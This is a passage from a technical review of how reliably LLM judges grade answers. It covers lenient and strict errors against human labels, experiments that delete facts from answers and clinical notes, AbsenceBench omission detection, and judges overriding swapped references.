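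It is also easy to misread P₊. Thakur and colleagues take values above 0.5 as a sign that judges lean toward "correct" when in doubt. But this doesn't mean that such a judge gives inflated scores. If s is the share of answers that people call correct, the equations imply

judge's score − human score = (1 − P_c)(P₊ − s)

The judge's score is too high only if P₊ is greater than s. GPT-4 Turbo's P₊ of 0.69 is close to the average human score of 69.8%, so its errors should nearly cancel out. It wrongly rejected about 4% of correct answers and wrongly accepted about 9% of incorrect ones. Correct answers were more than twice as common as incorrect ones, so each kind of error affected a little under 3% of all answers.

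This explains how GPT-4 Turbo could accept most under-specified answers and still score most models lower than humans did. But the coin model doesn't predict the individual scores well. It implies that GPT-4 Turbo should overrate any model with a human score below 69%. Four of the nine models were in that range, and GPT-4 Turbo underrated three of them. For JudgeLM, a small model trained to grade answers, the estimates don't even fit the average. They imply an average of about 54, while the paper's scores average 74.5.

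### Two models with the same true score

A judge that is lenient only with incomplete answers favors whichever model gives more of them. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and people mark 700 of each model's answers correct. Model A's other answers are mostly wrong, while more of model B's are under-specified. The judge's acceptance rates below are made up but close to GPT-4 Turbo's.

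| | Model A: answers | Model A: accepted | Model B: answers | Model B: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 679 | 700 | 679 |
| Plainly wrong | 260 | 5 | 200 | 4 |
| Under-specified | 40 | 26 | 100 | 66 |
| Total | 1,000 | 710 | 1,000 | 749 |

The judge accepted 65% of model A's under-specified answers, but this doesn't show in its overall results, which look excellent. It agreed with people on 679 correct answers, 255 wrong ones and 14 under-specified ones, for 94.8% agreement and a pi of about 0.875. It gave the model a score of 71.0, one point above the true 70.0.

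Model B scores 74.9, although it is no more accurate than model A by the human rule. The extra 3.9 points come from 60 questions that model B answered vaguely and model A got plainly wrong. Agreement falls to 90.9% and pi to about 0.77, even though the judge treats each type of answer almost exactly as before. A developer who checked the judge only on model A would not detect this.

The bias can also change a ranking. Suppose a third model has 720 correct answers, 260 wrong ones and 20 under-specified ones. At the same acceptance rates, it would score about 71.6. That is more than three points below model B, although the third model's true score is two points higher.

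Whether this happens depends on how much models differ in vagueness. Thakur and colleagues compared the errors of the base and chat versions of Llama-2 70B on the 400 questions. The chat version named wrong entities much more often, but the two made most other kinds of error about equally often. Judges catch nearly all wrong-entity answers, so their leniency toward incomplete answers should barely affect how these two models compare.

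The strongest judges did reverse the order of one pair of models. People gave the chat version of Mistral 7B 60.75% and that of Llama-2 13B 56.5%, but GPT-4 Turbo gave them 56.5% and 59.0%. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B also put Llama-2 13B ahead. Vague answers may have contributed, but they probably don't fully explain the reversal, because containment, which normally rejects such answers, also reversed the pair, with 44.0% and 46.25%. However, containment can accept a response that mentions the right name among wrong ones. Mistakes in the human labels could also have contributed.

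A strict but consistent rule may be good enough for ranking models. Containment scored all nine models at least 10 points lower than humans did, but ranked them in nearly the same order. Thakur and colleagues also compared rankings on random sets of six models. The average rank correlation with human rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.99 for containment, 0.98 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.93 for Llama-3 70B.

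### A legal benchmark where the judge was too strict

*Beyond Case Law* found errors in the opposite direction. Its benchmark includes 876 questions that members of the public sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's official answers as references. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, both answered the questions and judged the answers. Its strict errors (10.8% of all answers) far outnumbered its lenient ones (0.9%), which put its score about ten points below the score based on human labels. GPT-4o did not favor its own answers here, though this is a common concern when models grade themselves.

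The researchers describe the strict errors in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, they say the judge may reject an under-specified answer that is consistent with the facts, while a person would accept it. But in their closer analysis of examples, they say these errors mostly occurred when the official answer was short and the model's answer was more detailed.

Their example of a strict error has features of both. Someone asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air can go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp may fall under an exemption for places with outside airflow, and that the local fire station should settle the details. GPT-4o listed eight kinds of exempt location, including places with outside airflow. Its answer is more detailed than the reference but doesn't specify which exemption covers the ramp, and it omits the advice to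 consult the fire station. The judge rejected the answer, but the human graders accepted it.

The example of a lenient error also involves missing information. The question was when a military building needs its first fire inspection if nobody knows when it was approved for use. The official answer is to ask the Ministry of National Defense for the date. GPT-4o suggested checking the rules or asking the fire authorities, and the judge accepted this. The researchers say people marked such answers down for being too general and omitting a necessary name. But their comment on this example criticizes the judge for insisting on the ministry's name, which would be a reason to reject the answer the judge accepted.

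Each study gave its human graders and its judges different rules, which could explain much of why the judges were too lenient in one study and too strict in the other. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, the judges may never have seen the human graders' rule against incomplete answers. *Beyond Case Law* instructed its judge to accept an answer only if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official one. The human graders in that study seem to have been more forgiving, at least if the first of the two descriptions is right.

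The earlier example of model A shows how large this effect can be. Under the strict human rule, the judge made 21 strict errors and 31 lenient ones in 1,000 answers. Suppose the human graders had accepted incomplete answers and the judge's verdicts stayed the same. The 26 under-specified answers that the judge accepted would no longer be errors, and the 14 that it rejected would become strict errors. The judge would then have 35 strict errors and 5 lenient ones, so it would look too strict.

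The human rule could explain the direction of the errors in the legal data, but it less easily explains their number. Model A rejects 3% of complete answers and 35% of incomplete ones. At those rates, about 27% of all the legal answers would have to be incomplete to produce 10.8% strict errors. That is possible, because official answers about fire regulations often contain several points and a model can easily miss one. But if most of the strict errors were answers with too much detail, as the closer analysis suggests, a stricter human rule on omissions would remove few of them.

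## Experiments that remove part of a correct text

Comparisons with human labels can't fully separate a judge's failure to notice missing information from its other mistakes. In the trivia data, for example, an answer that named too few monarchs could also name a wrong one. Researchers can avoid this problem by deleting a known piece of a correct text and having the judge score both versions. The deletion adds nothing false, so a consistent fall in the score must come from the missing piece.

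For the Brontë question, the judge would score "Charlotte, Emily and Anne" and then "Charlotte and Emily". Researchers usually add a control that makes the text false instead of shorter, such as "Charlotte, Emily and Maria". If the judge lowers its score for the false version but not for the shortened one, general carelessness can't explain the difference. Someone still has to decide whether a good answer needed the deleted part.

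### Long answers from a chatbot

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer several hundred prompts and then damage its own answers in specified ways. Graduate students checked the results and kept a damaged answer only if it deserved a lower score. The final set of 2,400 altered answers also includes 516 harmless rewrites, which should not lose points.

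GPT-4 Turbo made answers less complete in three ways. It removed a critical fact from 69 answers, made 100 do less than the prompt explicitly asked for, and made another 90 vague, irrelevant or lacking in context. Only some of the changes in this last group are clear omissions.

The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, now acting as the judge, failed to penalize each type. The last column gives the range across five ways of making a fact false.

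| What the judge had to do | Fact removed | Less than asked | Vague, irrelevant or lacking context | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score | 94% | 68% | 91% | 56–70% |
| Give an explanation and a score | 64% | 43% | 67% | 46–59% |
| The same, with a scoring guide | 99% | 92% | 98% | 64–77% |
| Compare with the original answer as reference | 52% | 32% | 36% | 0–9% |

Without a reference, the judge also missed many false facts, so part of the problem was general insensitivity. The scoring guide seems to have made things worse, but it came with a 1-to-3 scale, which leaves little room for a small deduction.

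The reference helped much more with false facts than with missing ones. However, the last row uses a different measure, in which a flaw counts as missed only if the answer got a perfect 10. By that measure, the judge missed 36 of 69 removed facts but only 17 of 414 false ones. It also withheld a perfect score from 37% of the harmless rewrites, compared with 48% of the answers with a fact removed. This comparison is rough because the harmless rewrites covered other kinds of prompts too, but it suggests that many of the apparent detections of removed facts were just strict scoring.

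This problem is even clearer with Llama-3 70B as the judge. It gave a perfect score to only 13% of the harmless rewrites, so its 6% rate for answers with a fact removed is less impressive than it looks.

GPT-4 Turbo also performed poorly when given the complete and shortened answers side by side, without being told which was the original. Doddapaneni and colleagues had it choose the better answer twice, once in each order. Depending on the instructions, it failed to choose the complete answer consistently in 65% to 93% of the pairs with a removed fact. In those pairs, it either rated the two answers equally good or changed its verdict when the order changed, but it never chose the shortened answer in both orders.

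A judge might detect a flaw but treat it as too small to affect the score. To check this, the researchers took 904 damaged answers that the explaining judge had not penalized and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to search the judge's explanations for any mention of an error. It found mentions in 140 of the 904. These included 6 of the 43 unpenalized answers that did less than asked, but none of the 44 with a fact removed. The judge therefore seems to have failed to detect the removed facts, unless GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked some mentions.

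These judges date from 2024, so the percentages are poor estimates of how current models perform.

### Clinical notes with a missing fact

A more recent experiment, from August 2026, concerns AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a conversation between a doctor and a patient. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges the transcript of the conversation and a note to check. The judges had no short reference answer, and the missing fact was in the transcript among a great deal of other talk.

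Notes written by clinicians would be the obvious starting point. But when Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes from two public collections with their transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and many of the discrepancies were missing facts. They therefore made their own clean notes:

1. A language model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and three model critics checked the list. In a test on consultations for which people had already written down the facts, this step recovered 646 of 650. That figure excludes 3 of the 30 test runs, which failed the critics' check.
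2. The researchers used the list to correct the clinician's note. Of the 98 corrected notes, 17 still failed the strictest check, but the researchers kept them.
3. They deleted one fact from a clean note. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, so they sometimes removed every mention and sometimes deliberately left a trace.
4. A panel of models from different developers checked each newly made deletion. It accepted 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely and 114 of 151 attempts to leave a trace. Most of the failed complete removals had left the fact somewhere in the note or made the text read unnaturally.

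The result was 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and a flawed one. In 298 pairs, the flawed note omits a fact, such as a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In the other 202, it adds or alters a statement. The main results cover 495 pairs, because the researchers excluded five whose consultations they had used to develop prompts.

Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note a lower score, with ties counting as half:

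D = (W + T/2) / N

W is the number of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower, T is the number of ties, and N is the total number of pairs. A judge that always gives both notes the same score gets 0.5, as does one that guesses.

One judge gave each note a single score from 0 to 10 for accuracy and completeness. It scored the note with the omission lower than the other note in 27% of pairs, the same in 63%, and higher in 10%. Counting each tie as half gives 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585.

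Fox and colleagues tested eight designs, all using the same GPT-family model with extended reasoning turned off. The designs differed in whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that nothing important was missing. They also differed in the form of the verdict and in whether the researchers used one response or combined eight.

| Told to check | Verdict | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
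|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support only | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Support only | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Support only | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

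Across all eight designs, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The first four designs did not ask the judges to look for omissions, so their low omission scores are hardly failures. The other four are the fairer test, and the best of them reached only 0.634 on omissions.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no clean version to compare it with. In this setting, the best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the prompt and asking repeatedly did not produce a usable detector. Having the model check facts one at a time recovered some of the lost ability to detect omissions.

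In 57 of the 293 omission pairs in the main results, the deleted fact still appears in full elsewhere in the note. A reader of such a note would lose little information, so a judge could reasonably score it the same as the clean note. The best design scored 0.526 on these pairs. It scored 0.690 when the fact was completely gone, still far below its 0.939 on added or altered content.

Scores also depended somewhat on the importance of the missing fact. The best design scored 0.683 on omissions that the researchers' grading models rated critical and 0.568 on those rated peripheral. The distinction matters because a good clinical note can leave out many details from the conversation.

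Fox and colleagues also found a gap between omissions and other errors when they repeated two of the designs with a judge from Google's Gemini family. It scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. With the better design, the judge flagged about a fifth of individual notes with an omission and fewer than 4% of clean ones. This model could not run with reasoning turned off, so the improvement may come from the reasoning rather than the model family.

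### How far to trust the clinical result

All 202 control pairs, which have added or altered content, come from an earlier version of the benchmark, while 185 of the 293 omission pairs are new. If the older controls were unusually easy, the gap between omissions and controls would look larger than it is.

Fox and colleagues respond that the best design's gap grows from 0.305 to 0.329 when they use only the new omission pairs. The controls in that comparison are still old, so it doesn't settle the matter. The other 108 omission pairs are a better check. The reported figures imply that the best design scored about 0.61 on the new pairs and about 0.675 on the others. If those others came from the same earlier work as the controls, the gap within that batch would still be about 0.26.

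There is also outside evidence that the judges can recognize false content. The researchers ran the best design on 156 medical texts with errors that physicians had labeled for a different project, and it scored 0.827. They had no comparable outside set for omissions.

Artificial deletions may also differ from the omissions that scribes make. A scribe may compress several symptoms into a vague phrase, whereas the benchmark removes only one fact from a note. The researchers set score cutoffs on the benchmark, but none of them worked without adjustment on 261 notes from commercial scribes.

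The lead author, Sebastian Fox, lists a contact address at a company called Composo. The paper describes one of the judges it tests as running in "our own production evaluation", which indicates that the company evaluates AI output. Composo may benefit from a finding that ordinary judges fail and a different design works better. However, the group's own judge did no better than the rest, scoring 0.886 on added or altered content and 0.518 on omissions.

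The little evidence from people suggests that omissions are not inherently harder to find than errors, so the gap may have something to do with how language models work. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the objective errors. The comparison is limited because reviewing messages is a different task from comparing a note with a transcript.

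### Finding the missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) simplified the task by removing the need to judge what was important. It gave models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines missing, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and sets of code changes. A short conventional program could solve the task perfectly.

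The score was F1, this time for the overlap between the lines a model listed and the lines that were missing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 14 models, averaging 71.2% when it could reason before answering. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code.

For comparison, the researchers inserted extra lines into poems and code instead of deleting any, and asked three of the models to find them:

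| Model | Poems: inserted | Poems: omitted | Code: inserted | Code: omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 73.5% | 97.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.5% | 30.2% | 92.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5% | 32.8% | 86.2% | 29.0% |

The average difference is 56.9 percentage points, but the comparison favors insertions. The inserted lines were about Harry Potter, and the prompt told the models so, which means a model could find such a line in a poem without consulting the original. Lines from another poem by the same author would have made a fairer control.

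Fu and colleagues also varied the share of missing lines from zero to one half. Models generally did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. The researchers suggest that more deletions create longer gaps, which let a model copy several consecutive lines once it finds where a gap starts.

The way F1 is calculated may also explain part of the pattern. A model that finds every missing line but wrongly lists five others scores an F1 of 80% if 10 lines were missing and about 98% if 100 were. The result matters for grading either way, because an incomplete answer often lacks just one item.

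### Can attention explain the difference?

Fu and colleagues propose that the difficulty comes from attention, the operation that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. The model first splits the text into tokens. At each position i, it then assigns a weight to every token j that it can draw on:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The query vector qᵢ represents the kind of information that is relevant at position i, and the key vector kⱼ represents the kind of information token j contains. Both vectors have length d. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on that key's token. The model then uses these weights to take a weighted average of information from the tokens.

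If the reference is "9 November 1989" and the answer is "10 November 1989", the "10" has a key, so the model can compare it with the "9" and detect the conflict. If the answer is just "November 1989", it has no token for the day. The sum in the formula includes only tokens that are present, so the missing day contributes nothing to it.

The attention weights also have to add up to 1, so a search for a missing day still returns information from other tokens, such as "November", which match the reference. To detect the omission, the model has to look for the reference's "9" in the answer and then represent that nothing matches. The formula doesn't rule this out, but it takes more than retrieving a token.

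To test the explanation, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line, which gave the models something to attend to. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, though less.

The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A marker shows where each gap is and how many lines are missing, which would make the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty. Even with markers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9% on code, compared with 97.1% for inserted lines.

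Attention alone also can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, scored 91.4% on number sequences but only 35.7% on code, since it used the same attention mechanism for both. Fu and colleagues did not measure any model's attention weights, and they describe their account as an initial hypothesis.

### What this means for grading against a reference

When a judge grades the answer "November 1989" against the reference "9 November 1989", the missing day is visible in the reference. The attention explanation therefore applies only if the judge checks each part of the answer against the reference without also checking each part of the reference against the answer. A judge that does both can start from the "9" and look for it in the answer.

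The original document in *AbsenceBench* plays the same role as a reference, and the models still missed many lines. A model can therefore overlook an omission even when the prompt contains the missing item. But the poems had between 100 and 1,000 lines, while the reference for the Berlin question has only three words, so checking each word should be much easier.

The transcripts in the clinical experiment are less like a reference because they contain the missing fact but don't mark it as something the note must include. The judge has to find the fact, decide that it matters and search the note for it. Poor performance on this task doesn't imply that a judge would miss the absence of a day in a short date.

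The closest evidence on reference-based grading comes from Doddapaneni and colleagues. Their judge gave full marks to about half of the answers with a critical fact removed, even when it was given the complete answer. Those answers were also long, and none of the three experiments tests a judge on a short factual answer with part removed and a short reference.

For short answers, a simpler possible explanation is that the judges in Thakur and colleagues' trivia experiment detected the missing day but treated "December" as good enough. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could delete the day from correct answers and tell the judge that the day is required. If the judge still accepted the shortened answers, it would probably be missing the gap or failing to follow the instruction. If it rejected them, its earlier leniency would more likely reflect a looser standard.

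## Experiments in which the answer matches the reference

Researchers have also tested judges on answers with nothing missing. If the reference and the answer are both "9 November 1989", rules about completeness don't matter, and a grader that follows the reference has to accept the answer. Judges nearly always accept matching answers on ordinary questions. But some have at times rejected answers copied straight from the reference list, and many reject a matching answer when the reference contradicts what they learned in training.

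### Copied references and dummy answers

Thakur and colleagues gave their judges four kinds of made-up answers to trivia questions. One kind copied a reference answer word for word, so the judges should always have marked it correct. The other three were "Yes", "Sure" and a repetition of the question, all of which they should always have marked incorrect.

Some judges marked copied references as wrong, although exact match would have accepted every one. Judges did well on dummy answers that repeated the question, but less well on "Yes" and "Sure". The paper shows the rates only in a chart, without exact numbers, and its text names only Llama-2 70B as misgrading many of the dummy answers. That judge was also very lenient in the main experiment, so its errors here may mostly come from the same tendency to mark answers correct.

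The researchers conjecture that judges may accept "Yes" and "Sure" because they grade one of the references by mistake. A judge can compare a wrong author's name with the right one, but "Yes" has so little to do with the question that the judge may mistake a reference for the answer. The researchers say that confirming this would take more research. The conjecture can't explain the rejected copies, because a judge that graded a reference by mistake would still accept it.

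The order of the references may explain some of those rejections. Thakur and colleagues showed judges the same question and answer with the references in three different orders, and counted how often a judge gave the same verdict all three times. The larger judges were consistent, while the smaller ones, apart from Mistral 7B, changed their verdicts more often. An answer was more likely to pass if the matching reference came early in the list. For example, when a question asked what Aberdeen is known as, Llama-2 7B accepted the answer "Granite City" with one ordering of the references and rejected it with another, even though nearly every reference was a variant of that name.

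A small judge might therefore reject an answer copied from the references because the matching reference is far down the list. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they noticed that small judges sometimes graded from their own knowledge instead of the references.

### Replacing the reference with a false one

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a judge's knowledge and the reference disagree. One of their questions was who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. They replaced the original reference, Gianluigi Buffon, with Jens Lehmann, then had the judge grade an answer naming Lehmann. That answer matches the reference the judge was given but contradicts the judge's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training).

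For each question, the researchers had an original reference, a swapped reference and a full-sentence answer written to fit each. This gives four pairings. The judge should accept the two in which answer and reference match and reject the other two. With N questions, each type of reference is therefore graded 2N times, and the two accuracies and the gap between them are:

ACC(original) = right verdicts under original references / 2N

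ACC(swapped) = right verdicts under swapped references / 2N

gap = ACC(original) − ACC(swapped)

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that ignores the reference and grades perfectly on the facts gets everything right under the original references and everything wrong under the swapped ones, so its gap is 100 points. A judge that rejects every answer whenever the reference looks false has a gap of 50 points.

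The researchers drew 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and the science dataset SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA, which labels facts by how quickly they change. The thirteen judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models, and they all used the SimpleQA grading prompt.

The researchers swapped references in two main ways. A random swap replaces the reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a person for a person. A plausible swap replaces it with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges judged it to be the correct answer.

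The table shows how often three of the judges gave the right verdict on SciQ with random swaps.

| Reference | Answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | accept | 96.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Original | Swapped | reject | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.2% |
| Swapped | Original | reject | 85.5% | 74.6% | 91.8% |
| Swapped | Swapped | accept | 14.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% |
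| Original | Both | overall accuracy | 98.5% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Swapped | Both | overall accuracy | 49.8% | 85.2% | 95.3% |

(The overall accuracies come from a separate table in the paper and differ from the averages of the rows above by up to about 1.5 points.)

GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched a swapped reference. It also rejected most of the original answers, which were true but didn't match that reference, so it wasn't grading by the facts alone. It behaved more as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and what the model had learned in training, which hardly any answer can do when the two conflict.

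The other two judges in the table, GPT-5 and the reasoning Qwen model, usually accepted an answer that matched the swapped reference, but they also accepted some true answers that contradicted it. In the terms used for human labels, their errors were mainly lenient, while GPT-4o's were mainly strict. On SciQ, nine of the thirteen judges did worse on the matching pair than on the other three pairings. The exceptions were GPT-5, both reasoning versions of Qwen-3 and the ordinary Qwen-2.5-72B.

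GPT-5's largest drop in accuracy on any dataset, with either kind of swap, was 2.8 points. Lee and colleagues therefore overstate the problem for GPT-5 when they write that all the judges lost substantial accuracy.

Larger models were not reliably better. On NQ-Open with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-32B had a gap of 30.4 points, compared with 23.7 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to help more. On SciQ, the ordinary Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 49.3 points, and the reasoning version had a gap of 13.8. But the benefit was small for the 4B model, whose reasoning version still fell from 98.3% to 58.3%.

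Random swaps generally caused larger gaps than plausible ones. For GPT-4o, the SciQ gap was 48.7 points with random swaps and 22.0 with plausible ones. The researchers suggest that random swaps conflict more strongly with the judge's stored knowledge. But some of the random references are absurd. When a question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the swapped reference is the actor Bing Russell. A judge might treat this as a mistake in the data, much as a person would.

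Absurd references may also help explain why SciQ had the largest gaps and PopQA much smaller ones. PopQA consists largely of "who" questions, so replacing one person with another still leaves an answer of the right kind. Only four SciQ questions had a person as the answer, compared with 585 in PopQA. Many scientific answers are ordinary nouns, and matching them by type probably does little to prevent absurd swaps. Lee and colleagues add that judges are likely to have learned stable scientific facts well, which would make them less likely to accept a false reference.

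### Does the judge's own knowledge cause the failure?

The researchers first asked each judge the questions directly. When a judge's answer disagreed with the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap nearly disappeared. The researchers conclude that judges can follow the grading procedure when the reference agrees with their knowledge, so the earlier failures are unlikely to come from trouble with the instructions or format.

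This result supports their explanation less clearly than it seems. In this experiment, the *original* reference contradicts the judge's belief. If the judge consistently favored its belief over the reference, it should do badly with the original reference and well with the swapped one, which would make the gap clearly negative. A gap near zero means the judge did about equally well with both.

The likely reason is that judges are less sure of facts they get wrong. The experiment covers only questions on which the judge's answer differed from the reference (327 of the 1,000 for GPT-4o). The judge may have had only weak beliefs about these questions and so followed either reference. If so, the explanation would need to be narrowed to say that a judge overrides the reference when its own belief is strong, not whenever the two disagree.

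Two other comparisons fit this narrower version. In one, the researchers replaced people's names with either very popular or obscure names, measured by Wikipedia page views. For instance, they replaced John Hurt with Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man. Every judge showed a larger gap with popular names. A judge with a lot of information about Dwayne Johnson can confidently rule him out for the part, but it has less reason to reject an obscure name.

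The other comparison used FreshQA's labels. Gaps were small for facts that change quickly and larger for stable ones. Judges are probably less confident about facts that keep changing, but the two groups of questions may also differ in other ways.

The researchers also read GPT-4o's written reasoning for 50 random swaps that it had graded correctly with the standard prompt but incorrectly when told to reason first. In all 50, it used its own knowledge to override the reference. For the Mowgli question, it wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan. Because the researchers sampled only cases where reasoning had made the verdict worse, the sample can't show how common such overrides are. It does confirm that GPT-4o sometimes identifies the conflict and rejects the reference, so these errors don't come from failing to see that the two names match.

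These findings don't directly explain why judges accept incomplete answers, because the incomplete answer "November 1989" doesn't contradict the reference or any accurate information the judge has learned about the Berlin Wall.

### Telling the judge to follow the reference

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The direct version warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to grade only by the reference. Another gave worked examples with swapped references. A third had the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict (chain of thought), and the fourth took a majority vote over several such responses. The table shows GPT-4o's gap in percentage points on two of the datasets.

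| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Direct instruction | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Chain of thought | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Chain of thought with majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction reduced the gap on all four datasets, but only slightly for plausible swaps. With random swaps, a gap of 34.1 points remained on SciQ. GPT-4o therefore often failed to follow the reference even when the prompt described this situation. In most cases, the worked examples made little difference or made things worse.

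Chain of thought reduced the gap for plausible swaps on every dataset. It increased the gap for random swaps on three datasets but reduced it on PopQA, from 27.1 to 15.7, although the researchers describe the effect on random swaps as an increase.

On SciQ, chain of thought also changed the kind of error. A gap of 66.2 points means accuracy under the swapped references was at most 33.8%, below the 50% GPT-4o could have got by rejecting every answer. GPT-4o must have accepted at least 32% of the original answers despite the swapped references, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt. Writing out its reasoning seems to have moved it closer to grading by the facts alone.

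The gap has causes other than the wording of the SimpleQA prompt. With a grading prompt that Kamalloo and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was even larger, at 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones.

### How much this matters for real references

Random swaps produce references that no benchmark maker would write, such as Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, so they provide little evidence of how often judges fail in practice. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their references are artificial but argue that a judge should follow the reference regardless of the answer the model would give itself. They needed false references to create a conflict between the two under controlled conditions.

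Their argument is strongest for benchmarks that deliberately contradict common knowledge, for example by asking about a passage with altered facts. Every reference in such a benchmark may conflict with what the judge learned in training, so even a modest tendency to override references could distort the score.

In ordinary factual benchmarks, the natural counterpart of a swapped reference is one that is wrong or out of date, and following it isn't always desirable. Suppose a benchmark from 2021 asks who the British monarch is and gives "Elizabeth II" as the reference. A judge that follows the reference will reject "Charles III", which has been correct since 2022. A judge that overrides the reference will accept it, but the swapped-reference experiment would count that verdict as an error. This is a real concern because fact checks by Feng and colleagues showed that many answers people had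 labeled incorrect by comparing them with references were factually correct.

Overriding the reference does harm when the reference is newer than the judge's knowledge. If the reference is "Charles III" but the judge's training data ends in 2021, the judge may reject a correct answer. Plausible swaps come closest to this case, because the reference is believable but wrong as far as the judge knows. With those swaps, GPT-4o rejected about 20% of matching answers on FreshQA and about 40% on SciQ.

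Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 references are newer than the judge's knowledge, and that a model answers all 20 correctly. If the judge rejects 20% to 40% of those answers, it marks four to eight correct answers wrong, and the model's score falls by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. The loss may well be smaller, since the references most likely to be new concern fast-changing facts, for which Lee and colleagues found small gaps. It could still change the order of closely ranked models, particularly if one is more up to date than another.

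Judges rarely reject a matching answer when the reference is true and familiar. In the random-swap experiment, all thirteen judges accepted at least 96% of matching answers with the original SciQ references.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides a much larger check, using mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. GPT-5 judged whether models' answers were equivalent to the official ones. For problems with whole-number answers, a conventional program could also extract the model's final answer and check whether it exactly matched the official one. The program did this for 70,431 of 95,072 responses, and its verdict agreed with GPT-5's on 99.31% of them.

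Of the remaining 483 disagreements, 351 were answers that only GPT-5 accepted and 132 were answers that only GPT-5 rejected. These 132 apparent strict errors are 0.19% of the responses, and many were probably not errors. The program sometimes had to guess which number in a long solution was the final answer, and these guesses accounted for 463 of the 483 disagreements. When the final answer was clearly marked or was the whole response, GPT-5 and the program disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses.

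This is good evidence that a strong judge can recognize matching whole numbers, but it doesn't test whether the judge will follow a reference that conflicts with its own answer. Park and colleagues' prompt contains the response and the official answer but not the exam question, so GPT-5 had little basis for working out its own answer. Leaving out the question might also prevent some overrides on factual benchmarks, but the judge then couldn't tell whether "November 1989" is incomplete, because that depends on whether the question required the day.

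## Repeated grading of the same answer

Researchers can also test a judge without human labels or altered texts by having it grade the same answer more than once. If it accepts "November 1989" in one run and rejects it in the next, at least one verdict is wrong. They can also compare verdicts from two different judges. Neither comparison shows which verdict is right, and a judge can be consistent but wrong, as when it accepts "November 1989" every time although the rule requires the day.

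### Systematic error and fluctuation

Verdicts vary partly because a language model normally picks each token at random, with some tokens more probable than others. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable token.

Feng and colleagues split a judge's error on an answer into two parts. Let Y be the human label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), s the judge's score in one run, and m the mean of its scores over many runs. Then

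s − Y = (m − Y) + (s − m)

The first part, m − Y, is the systematic error, which is the same in every run. The second part, s − m, is the fluctuation, which averages out to zero. If the runs are independent, averaging the scores from R runs divides the standard deviation of the fluctuation by √R but leaves the systematic error unchanged.

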